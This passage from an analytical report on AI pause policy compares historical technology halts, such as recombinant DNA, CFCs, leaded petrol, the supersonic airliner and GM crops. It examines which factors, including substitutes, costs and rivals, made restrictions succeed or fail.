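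A better experiment would vary the danger, the cost and China's participation independently. Half the participants would read about job losses and half about extinction. In each group, a random half would learn that a pause would cost their household $2,400, and a separately drawn half would learn that China had agreed to stop and admit inspectors. Everyone would then choose between a pause and mandatory safety standards. Researchers would need about 8,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point effect from any one of these changes, fewer than Battiston and colleagues recruited.

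## Earlier technologies that were halted or restricted

In five earlier disputes, scientists and governments stopped or restricted a technology before anyone had proved that their worst fears were justified. They gave something up by doing so, unlike people who answer a survey about a pause.

### Gene splicing, 1974 to 1977

By the early 1970s biologists could make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to the DNA of another. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Paul Berg's at Stanford University, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg put off the experiment because he could not be certain that his staff would be safe.

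Other laboratories soon found easier ways to splice genes, and in July 1974 Berg raised the objection with the whole field. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The group had almost no data and admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

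Many biologists protested against the pause on recombinant DNA research, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume the work under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, turned the rules into detailed guidelines in 1976. Riskier experiments needed better-sealed laboratories and bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million should survive outside.

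The biologists could pause their own experiments because the people who feared the work were also the people planning it. The field was small enough for its leaders to meet in one room, and the NIH paid for most of the research, so it could later cut off funding to anyone who ignored its guidelines. No one fell behind their rivals by pausing, because the rivals had stopped too.

The gene-splicing moratorium also caused little disruption or financial loss. It lasted about seven months and covered two kinds of experiment, so biologists could do other work in the meantime. Gene splicing had no products yet, and no investors were waiting for a return.

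Commercial interest in gene splicing had already begun during the moratorium, however. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974. Both named inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had signed Berg's letter. Berg worried that news of the patent would derail the talks on safety, and few people at Asilomar knew about it. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, so if Berg had written his letter three years later, he would have been asking companies to stop. By 1977 scientists were racing to make human insulin in bacteria, and a university team in San Francisco used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, apparently by mistake.

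Participants disagree about what the moratorium did for public trust. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, thinks scientists gained credibility by raising the danger themselves, before anyone accused them. He doubts the method would work in later disputes, where people have money at stake or hold opposing moral views. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, remembers five years of recriminations after the conference. He ran the NIH for most of that time, while members of Congress introduced a dozen bills to regulate the research and passed none. When the heads of AI companies warned about their own work in 2026, a White House adviser accused them of seeking regulatory capture, a charge that would have been harder to make against the biologists of 1974 because they had no market to protect.

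The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a separate halt in July 1976, after Harvard planned a new laboratory for the riskier experiments. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who disliked Harvard, warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". The council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed the two most secure kinds of laboratory, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the halt by three months, or by four according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*.

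The council also appointed a board of residents, none of whom had done biological research. Its members included a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. They heard 75 hours of testimony and concluded unanimously that the work could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In February 1977 the council adopted almost all of their advice, and even Vellucci voted for it.

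Cambridge Day (2026) reports that 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in the city. Harvard and MIT would have attracted many of them anyway, but the halt did not drive the industry away. The feared epidemics never occurred, in Cambridge or anywhere else, and the NIH began to relax its rules in 1979. One resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies recalls that stopping voluntarily had a drawback, because people took it as an admission that the work was dangerous.

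### Dangerous viruses, 2014 to 2017 and 2025

Biologists found it harder to agree about gain-of-function research, experiments that give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape and start a pandemic. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year from January 2012.

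Accidents at American government laboratories led the White House in October 2014 to stop new funding for work likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. That summer, the laboratories may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and discovered that they had contaminated a milder flu sample with H5N1. None of these accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment, but they made it easier to imagine a pathogen escaping from a laboratory.

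Experts disagreed widely about the danger. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby calculated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. Fouchier replied that his laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Even their lower figure is more than three million times his. Officials paused the funding anyway, so a halt evidently doesn't require experts to agree on the probability of disaster.

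The 2014 US pause on funding for gain-of-function virus research initially stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted about half of them. The pause set back a few research groups, some of which lost years of work. Virologists could study weakened strains or single proteins as a partial substitute, though supporters of the research thought they learned less from these. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began to review the riskiest proposals individually.

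In May 2025 President Trump signed an order cutting off federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other "countries of concern". He also suspended it in the United States until officials wrote a new policy. They missed the 120-day deadline. By then many Americans believed that Covid had come from a laboratory in Wuhan, although nobody had established this.

Trump was therefore willing to stop virus research that might cause a catastrophe, on disputed evidence, but he dismissed warnings about AI the following year. A few dozen grants were at stake in the virus research, which supports the view that governments decide based on cost. But voters also remembered Covid, so the contrast does not show whether cost or experience of a catastrophe explains the difference. Both virus pauses mainly required the government to stop funding research. Companies fund frontier AI training,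 so a president who wanted to stop it would need a law or an agreement with them.

### The supersonic airliner, 1963 to 1971

The American government was also paying for the supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that would fly faster than sound. President Kennedy committed federal money to it in June 1963, about seven months after Britain and France agreed to build Concorde. Supporters feared that foreign aircraft would take the market and damage American prestige. The government went ahead even though the research institute that supplied its market forecasts had found "no economic justification" for the programme.

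Primack and von Hippel (1974) report in *The Supersonic Transport* that Kennedy had asked for an aircraft weighing 350,000 pounds, but by the late 1960s Boeing's design weighed 750,000. A heavier aircraft makes a louder sonic boom, the explosive noise heard along its whole supersonic route. This danger was much better established than the others described here. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months, and more than 15,000 people complained.

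The physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and ran much of the early opposition to supersonic aircraft from his home in the evenings. Environmental groups joined later. In 1970 the administration's own environmental adviser, Russell Train, told Congress that 500 of these aircraft might add enough water vapour to the upper atmosphere to damage the ozone layer. This concern was speculative, and later research shifted attention from water vapour to nitrogen oxides in the exhaust.

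President Nixon commissioned two reviews of the supersonic transport (SST) programme in 1969. Both were unfavourable, but he continued the programme to keep America's lead in air transport. Congress had to approve the funding each year, which gave opponents repeated chances to stop it. Fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, published statements against the SST. The Department of Transportation sent each member of Congress a map of the contracts their state would receive. George Eads, a young economist at Princeton, responded with a map showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they got back.

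The Senate rejected funding for the supersonic transport (SST) by 52 to 41 in December 1970, and Congress ended the programme in March 1971. The Senate refused the administration's attempt to revive it in May by 58 to 37, according to The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971). The government had spent nearly $1 billion, and HistoryLink reports 7,500 layoffs. Passengers could already fly on ordinary jets, which were slower but much cheaper to run.

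The supersonic transport (SST) should have survived by James Q. Wilson's reasoning, since Boeing and its home state gained a great deal and each taxpayer lost only a little. An aide to one of Washington State's senators explained that it did not survive because trading votes and pressuring legislators works on an obscure subject but fails once the whole country is watching. This is some of the best evidence that public attention can defeat a well-placed industry, although the opponents were asking Congress to save money.

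Historians disagree about what decided the outcome. Primack and von Hippel think that noise and pollution attracted attention but that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, calls the sonic boom the key to the victory. The two explanations overlap, because an airliner that could not fly supersonically over land had fewer routes and so worse finances. *Supersonic flight*, a newspaper editorial from March 1971, observed that economists and ecologists were for once on the same side.

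Competition from foreign rivals turned out to be a poor reason to continue the American supersonic airliner program. Only 14 Concordes entered commercial service, and Britain and France never recovered their spending. The case has limited relevance to AI, because American officials could already see in 1969 that Concorde's prospects were doubtful, and few officials today think the same of Chinese AI.

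### Genetically modified crops in Europe, 1998 to 2004

The European Union stopped approving genetically modified (GM) crops in October 1998 without passing a law. Companies had added genes that let maize produce insecticide or let soya survive weedkiller. Opponents feared allergies, the spread of antibiotic resistance, and crops that would breed with wild plants or harm insects. There was little evidence for these harms, and the EU's scientific committees had generally judged the products safe. But British ministers had also said that beef was safe, until they announced in March 1996 that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people.

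Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, consumer groups and some small farmers campaigned against GM crops, and supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own brands. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM food and tracing it back to the farm. The European Commission had the power to approve crops when ministers deadlocked and had used it before, but it stopped doing so.

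A company needed permission to sell a GM crop in the EU, so governments could halt the technology by doing nothing. AI developers generally need no permission to train a model, so governments would have to act to stop them.

European consumers gave up little when the EU stopped approving new GM crops. Farmers could plant conventional seed instead, the first GM crops offered shoppers no obvious benefit, and livestock farmers could still import GM soya that the EU had already approved. American maize growers lost more, about $300 million a year in exports by the US government's estimate. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused "undue delay", but did not decide whether GM food was safe.

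By then the moratorium was over. The new labelling rules took effect in April 2004, and a month later the Commission approved a type of GM sweetcorn for import. But opposition continued after the ministers' conditions were met. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, saying that too many Europeans rejected the technology. In 2015 the EU let each country ban cultivation of GM crops, and 17 of the 28 did. Farmers in the EU still grow only one type of GM maize commercially, mostly in Spain. The EU moratorium is the best example for critics who expect a temporary pause on AI to become permanent or to drive companies abroad.

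Researchers explain Europe's halt on GM crops in different ways. George Gaskell and colleagues argued in 1999 that Americans trusted their regulators more and that European newspapers had covered the subject more heavily. Gregory Graff and David Zilberman argued in 2004 that European chemical companies had less reason than Monsanto to fight for GM crops, because they sold many of the pesticides the crops would replace. Distrust after mad cow disease explains the timing better, while the companies' interests help explain why opponents met so little resistance.

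### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer, 1974 to 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronics. They were cheap and not poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss, but it would let through more ultraviolet light and cause more skin cancer.

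DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, warned that the chemicals supported more than 200,000 American jobs, but promised to stop making them if credible research showed a serious threat. Shoppers and retailers acted before the federal government did. The maker of Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would remove CFCs from its sprays, and competitors followed. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, which cost consumers little because other propellants and pump sprays worked well enough.

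Most European governments declined to follow the American ban on CFC aerosols, and *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports an estimate that DuPont and other American manufacturers lost 20% of the world market as a result. Opponents of a one-country AI pause predict the same kind of loss. But the loss also gave American producers a reason to want the same rules for everyone.

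For several years the danger seemed to shrink. In the early 1980s the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of how much ozone CFCs would destroy from about 16% to between 2% and 4%. Public interest faded, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that no model had predicted. They could not yet prove that CFCs had caused it, but a hole was much easier to picture than a gradual decline, and environmental groups demanded immediate cuts in CFCs.

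DuPont changed its position in September 1986 and supported an international limit on CFC production. Its scientists had found that growing use of CFCs would cause serious ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. The company also had commercial reasons. CFCs earned little, while substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times as much and only a few companies had the skill to make them. Customers would not pay that price unless governments restricted the cheaper product. Refrigerator makers could tolerate the increase because the coolant was a small part of their total cost.

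President Reagan's cabinet was divided over how far to go. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted a freeze, then a 20% cut, then a further 30%. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led a group that questioned the science and opposed the last step. In May 1987 the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which had begun as a sceptic, produced an estimate. Moore (1987), in *Ozone Background Paper*, set out the figures for the United States:

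| Measure | Deaths from skin cancer avoided, among people alive or born by 2075 | Value of lives saved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze and 20% cut | 992,900 | $1,328 billion | At most $13 billion |
| Further 30% cut | 78,700 | $106 billion | No separate figure |

The benefits of the first two steps were about 100 times the costs, without counting cataracts, non-fatal cancers or damage to crops. That ratio explains how the case for cuts could prevail even though the danger was partly speculative. An official who gave the ozone models a 2% chance of being right would still have expected about $27 billion in benefits for $13 billion in costs. To reject the first cuts on economic grounds, Hodel's group would have had to be about 99% sure that the models were wrong.

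The cost estimate was probably too low for the complete phase-out of CFCs that governments later agreed to. *The High Cost Of Cool*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group that opposes most regulation, put the cost of this phase-out at $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion for American cooling equipment alone. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of the benefit Moore expected from the first, smaller cuts.

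The earlier break-even calculation for an AI pause follows the same logic but uses assumed numbers. Moore, by contrast, could take the number of deaths from a government risk assessment. Doctors already knew that ultraviolet light causes skin cancer, and only the amount of ozone loss was in serious doubt.

President Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 June 1987 that he did not have the answers on protecting the ozone layer. Within about a week he had approved every measure the State Department wanted. In September two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in ozone-depleting chemicals called CFCs by about 2000. Every country has since ratified it, and the ozone layer is recovering.

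Accounts differ on why the United States supported the Montreal Protocol. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, credited Secretary of State George Shultz, who argued for the treaty behind the scenes. Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, stresses the cost-benefit analysis and contrasts it with that of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, from which the United States expected to gain much less. A reply on a legal blog, *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, objects that politicians do not always act on the total costs and benefits to the nation. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) credits both Shultz and the economists, and adds that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened conservatives in the administration by June 1987. It also documents the State Department's warning that, without a treaty, courts would probably force the United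 States to cut CFCs alone.

Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on DuPont's pursuit of profit. The order of events partly supports them. DuPont accepted international limits eight months before the economists wrote their memo, so the memo cannot explain why industry resistance weakened. But DuPont's review had recommended only that production stay at its existing level, and the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* notes that company representatives were still telling Congress in 1987 that there was no imminent crisis. DuPont's interests made a treaty possible, but the cuts were probably as large as they were because of Shultz and the economists.

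## Earlier campaigns that lost to economic or strategic costs

Campaigns to stop or limit leaded petrol, nuclear weapons, nuclear power and greenhouse gases have mostly failed. Weak evidence does not explain these defeats, because scientists knew far more about lead poisoning in 1925 than biologists knew about the risks of gene splicing in 1974.

### Leaded petrol, 1922 to 1926

In the early 1920s chemists at General Motors found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which let carmakers build more powerful cars. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. Doctors already knew that lead builds up in the body, and a chemistry professor, William Mansfield Clark, had warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang over busy streets. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* reports that an official there advised against an investigation because it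 might take a year. General Motors instead paid the government's Bureau of Mines to investigate, under a contract that eventually let the companies approve the results before publication.

In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, and 35 of the other 44 fell seriously ill, many with hallucinations. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol. In May 1925 the Ethyl Corporation, the company set up to sell it, stopped sales nationwide.

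That month the Surgeon General, the head of the Public Health Service, called scientists, unions and companies to a conference. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, expected leaded petrol to poison people so slowly that nobody would notice until it was everywhere. He also pointed out that the Surgeon General could not ban the product, although officials would have had full authority over it if petrol were a food.

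The Surgeon General then appointed seven scientists to settle the question within about seven months. They examined 252 men, of whom 134 drove cars that ran on leaded petrol or worked in garages that handled it. Their report, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926), found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel if states regulated it. They warned that longer use might reveal chronic disease, and asked the government to keep studying the fuel. Sales resumed in 1926, but the government did not continue the research, and Ethyl's own scientists took it over.

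The study was too small to justify much confidence. If leaded petrol had seriously harmed one exposed person in 200 over those two years, a sample of 134 would have had about an even chance of including no victims. One in 200 Americans was more than half a million people. Henderson thought companies should have to prove that the fuel was safe, but most health officials at the conference wanted proof of harm before they would ban it, and harm that develops slowly takes years to prove.

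Kovarik (1994) argues in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* that the company chose lead over other viable gasoline additives. No foreign rival was about to overtake American carmakers, but Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who secretly advised Ethyl, still wrote that such products had to go ahead "if we are to survive among the nations".

The government finally moved to remove lead from petrol in December 1973, during the Arab oil embargo, when some senior officials thought this was politically impossible. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, recall drafting the rule as young employees of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Critics warned that as many as 50 refineries might not survive, but one small, old refinery closed. By then the EPA had authority that the Surgeon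 General had lacked, and it interpreted the law as allowing action without irrefutable evidence. A court had given it 30 days to decide. Carmakers also needed lead-free petrol because lead ruined their new catalytic converters. High energy costs were therefore not enough to prevent the rule once officials had the power to make it and a large industry needed lead-free petrol.

### The nuclear freeze, 1980 to 1984

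In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to check on the other. Her proposal is the closest of these cases to a conditional AI pause. Nobody doubted what the weapons could do, but people disagreed about whether a freeze would make war less likely.

As many as a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and polls found that about 70% of Americans favoured a nuclear freeze. Ten states held referendums on it that autumn, and voters in nine approved it. President Reagan argued that a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage and leave Moscow with no reason to negotiate cuts. His supporters in Congress proposed reducing weapons first and freezing them afterwards, and the House of Representatives chose this milder alternative by 204 votes to 202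 in August 1982.

The House passed a nuclear freeze resolution in May 1983, by 278 to 149, after adding a clause that would end the freeze if arms reductions did not follow. Within three weeks it voted to fund the MX, a new long-range missile that a freeze would have stopped. In October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set the freeze aside. The resolution would only have urged the president to negotiate, so members could vote for it without giving up any weapons. Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, lost 49 of the 50 states to Reagan in 1984, though mostly for other reasons.

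The movement did change some things. Reagan opened talks on long-range weapons in June 1982, probably sooner than he would have without the protests, and began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to abolish a class of missiles. Some historians give the protesters much of the credit, while others credit Gorbachev or Reagan's own horror of nuclear weapons. In 1992 Congress imposed one part of the freeze, a nine-month moratorium on nuclear tests. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia had stopped testing, so a moratorium no longer carried much strategic disadvantage. The danger of nuclear war had also fallen, which suggests that Congress cared more about the strategic disadvantage than about the size of the danger.

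### Nuclear power in Sweden and Germany

Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island. All three options on the ballot would eventually have ended nuclear power. The most popular option, with 39% of the vote, allowed Sweden to expand to 12 reactors and close them as fast as its need for electricity, jobs and welfare permitted. Parliament set 2010 as the deadline. Six reactors were running at the time of the vote, and 12 were running by 1985.

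The politicians of 1980 gave up almost nothing by setting a deadline 30 years away, and the condition about jobs and electricity gave their successors a reason to postpone closures. Sweden closed one reactor in 1999 and another in 2005. In 2010 parliament voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. Owners closed four more between 2015 and 2020, mainly because they were losing money. After electricity prices soared in 2022, a new government promised to expand nuclear power, and in 2023 parliament changed its goal from fully renewable electricity to electricity without fossil fuels. Six reactors are still running.

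Germany kept its promise to close its nuclear reactors, though a few months late. Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors in 2010, but it reversed that decision within days of the accident at Fukushima, Japan, in March 2011 and shut the oldest plants at once. Two weeks later Merkel's party still lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for nearly six decades, to a coalition led by the Greens. In June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the government let the last three run until mid-April 2023, then closed them.

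The German phase-out is therefore a poor example of a campaign that lost to economic costs. Germany burned more coal and gas and imported more electricity to replace the lost nuclear power. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the phase-out cost about $12 billion a year, mostly because dirtier air killed some 1,100 more people annually. This fits Sunstein's warning that precaution can create its own dangers. The German decision also shows that a government can accept a large cost after a frightening accident, even one on the other side of the world that did not change the safety of the country's own reactors.

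### The Kyoto Protocol, 1997 to 2001

In July 1997 the U.S. Senate voted 95 to 0 for *S. Res. 98* (1997), known as the Byrd-Hagel resolution after its main sponsors. The resolution opposed any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would bind rich countries without requiring developing countries, such as China and India, to limit their greenhouse gas emissions in the same period. That December, negotiators in Kyoto agreed that rich countries would cut their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012, with a target of 7% below for the United States.

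The sponsors disagreed about the danger. In the debate (Congressional Record, *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change*, 1997), Chuck Hagel said scientists had not come close to showing that there was a problem. Robert Byrd said there was enough evidence to act at once and was willing to give poorer countries easier targets as long as they started at the same time, but he still voted with Hagel. Officials who believe a warning may therefore make the same decision as those who don't if they think others will not share the cost.

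No one knew how large that cost would be. Hagel cited a trade union estimate of 1.25 to 1.5 million lost jobs and a newspaper article's figure of 250,000. Wendell Ford of Kentucky mentioned 600,000 a year. The Clinton administration had promised an estimate for more than a year, then abandoned the attempt about a week before the vote. It later estimated that family energy bills would rise by $70 to $110 a year, while an industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700 per household.

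President Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

### Sunstein's comparison of Montreal and Kyoto

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein asks why the United States led the world on ozone but refused to join the Kyoto Protocol on climate. Both dangers were global and slow to reverse, and no country could solve either alone. Sunstein argues that American officials expected the country to gain from the Montreal Protocol and lose from Kyoto. His cost and benefit figures come from the EPA for ozone and from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for climate.

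| Action | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, with other countries | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | $170 |
| Montreal's cuts, by the United States alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | $65 |
| Kyoto Protocol, with other countries | $12 billion | $325 billion | 4 cents |
| Kyoto's cuts, by the United States alone | About zero | $325 billion | About zero |

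*Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars.*

Cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did. The Kyoto Protocol's benefit, by contrast, was small because emissions from developing countries would keep growing. Nordhaus and Boyer expected the treaty to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100.

Other countries also preferred commitments that cost them little. Britain, whose chemical industry exported CFCs, resisted limits on them but supported Kyoto. By 1997 its emissions had already fallen 5% below their 1990 level. Russia, whose emissions had already fallen 30% below their 1990 level, agreed to keep them at or below that level. The Montreal Protocol also gave developing countries easier terms, including ten years in which they could use more CFCs, and the Senate ratified it with no votes against. Kyoto's exemption for China and India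 was therefore not enough by itself to prevent ratification. It mattered because it removed most of the treaty's benefit while leaving Americans with the cost.

Daniel Magraw, a US government official for most of the period, disputes this explanation in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008). He argues that climate science was too uncertain for such figures to mean much, and that no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis drove American policy. He blames a Congress hostile to regulation, the Bush administration's ties to the oil industry and the Senate's general reluctance to ratify environmental treaties. Accounts agree that when a staff member asked Bush why he would not sign, he said it wouldn't be "cool".

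Magraw is right that the calculations cannot have caused the 1997 vote, since Nordhaus and Boyer published theirs in 2000. But Sunstein claims only that senators had a rough sense that the treaty would cost a lot and achieve little, and the debate supports him. Magraw's reasons explain Bush's decision better than they explain why every Democrat who voted in 1997 supported the resolution.

A different criticism matters more for AI. In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, a reply to Sunstein, Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan (2008), then at the Congressional Budget Office, object that his figures turn a small, uncertain chance of enormous damage into a modest, certain loss. They suggest thinking of emission cuts as insurance. People insure their houses even though the average customer pays more than they get back, because a fire would ruin them. A government that thinks this way might accept a treaty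 that fails an ordinary cost-benefit test.

The earlier break-even calculation shows how widely the return on an AI pause can vary. It assumed that a country pausing alone would lose 2% of GDP, including the cost of falling behind, and remove half as much risk as a joint pause. If a joint pause would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.005 percentage points, pausing alone returns about 4 cents per dollar, as Kyoto did. At 8.7 points, it returns $65 per dollar, as Montreal's cuts did. Informed people hold views across that whole range, so an official can sincerely believe that a pause would return as little as Kyoto or as much as Montreal.

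### The cases side by side

| Case | Fear and evidence at the time | Who paid | Substitute | Could a rival gain? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Epidemics; speculative | Researchers, briefly | Other experiments | Little, since rivals paused too | Paused for about seven months, then resumed under rules |
| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | Noise, well established; ozone loss, speculative | Boeing and its workers | Ordinary jets | Yes, Concorde | Cancelled |
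| Chlorofluorocarbons, 1987 | Skin cancer; strong theory and a visible ozone hole | Producers and users | Yes, at a higher price | Yes, until the treaty | Cut by treaty, then phased out |
| Modified crops in the EU, 1998 | Allergies and harm to wildlife; little evidence | Seed companies and exporters | Conventional seed | Yes, foreign growers | No new approvals for over five years; many bans remain |
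| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | Pandemic; experts far apart | A few research groups | Partial | Possibly, foreign laboratories | Funding paused for three years |
| Leaded petrol, 1925 | Poisoning; proven for workers but not for the public | Ethyl and its owners | Other additives | No obvious foreign rival | Sales stopped for about a year, then resumed |
| Nuclear freeze, 1982 | Nuclear war; effects known, likelihood disputed | Armed forces and contractors | Negotiated reductions | Yes, if the Soviet Union cheated | Senate refused |
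| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Warming; growing but disputed evidence | Energy users and industry | Few cheap ones | Yes, exempt countries | United States never ratified it |
| Swedish nuclear power, 1980 | Reactor accident; rare but real | Owners and electricity users | Costly | Yes, foreign industry | Half the reactors closed; policy reversed |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | Reactor accident; rare but real | Owners, electricity users and people breathing dirtier air | Coal, gas, renewables and imports | Yes, foreign industry | All reactors closed |

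Of the factors in the table, a cheap substitute is the one most often associated with success. Europeans could eat non-GM maize and Americans could fly on subsonic jets, but nobody in 1997 had a cheap replacement for coal and oil. Leaded petrol is the main exception, since other additives existed but the companies preferred lead. A substitute seems to help most when the people who would have to switch would lose little or, like DuPont with CFCs, could profit.

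Campaigns also tended to succeed when officials could stop something by withholding money or approval. American officials funded the virus research and the airliner, and European governments had to approve each modified crop. The freeze and Kyoto needed new agreements, and in 1925 nobody in Washington had the authority to ban leaded petrol. There were two exceptions. Limits on CFCs succeeded although they needed a treaty, but by then the largest producer supported them. Sweden's government licensed reactors and owned the largest operator, but still kept half of the reactors. Frontier AI looks more like the failures on both counts. Private companies pay for the training and generally need no permission, and the substitute, continuing to use existing models, is worth less to them the more they have invested in the next one.

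Campaigns that won a halt did not consistently differ from those that lost in the strength of their evidence, their public support or the kind of danger they warned about. Biologists paused experiments in 1974 over a hypothetical danger, while leaded petrol returned after it had killed workers. The biologists' moratorium began with a letter from a few scientists, whereas the nuclear freeze campaign lost even though about 70% of Americans wanted a freeze. The freeze campaigners warned of the end of civilisation and the critics of leaded petrol warned of an everyday poison, and both lost. This counts against the idea that choosing the right danger to talk about is enough to win a halt.

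Governments sometimes rejected a proposal because a rival might gain from it, as with the nuclear freeze, but the United States cancelled its supersonic airliner even though Concorde was already flying. A country that gives up an airliner loses sales, whereas one that falls behind in nuclear weapons may lose a war. Officials who describe AI as a military race are implying that falling behind in AI carries the same risk as falling behind in nuclear weapons.

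### Why ten cases prove little

Six yes-or-no questions allow 64 combinations of answers, and ten cases can cover at most ten of them. A determined reader could probably find some combination that explains every outcome. Historians also know how each dispute ended, which affects what they notice. Because the treaty on CFCs worked, people remember that DuPont had substitutes for them, but hardly anyone checks whether substitutes existed in a dispute that never made the news.

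Two AI Impacts projects have tried to collect cases more systematically. *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for technologies that somebody could have profited from but gave up because of harm to others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which it estimates would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. If that estimate is roughly right, even a very large expected gain does not always overcome caution. But everyone would share the gain from a cooler planet, so no company stands to lose billions if governments refuse geoengineering. By Mancur Olson's reasoning, that makes refusal much easier.

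Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has assembled a longer list of about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, abandoned or declined to build a technology, though he cautioned that many needed much more analysis. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he argues that this happened to a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, even though many people at the time thought their development was inevitable. Some candidates may not be examples of restraint. Early electric cars, for instance, may have lost to petrol because their batteries were poor.

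These lists are good evidence that people can sometimes hold back a valuable technology. They cannot show how often attempts succeed, because they leave out the failures. A record of 160 successes would be excellent out of 200 attempts but poor out of 5,000. A better study would start with every serious proposal for a halt in some period, including forgotten ones, and record the costs, substitutes and rivals before looking up the outcomes.

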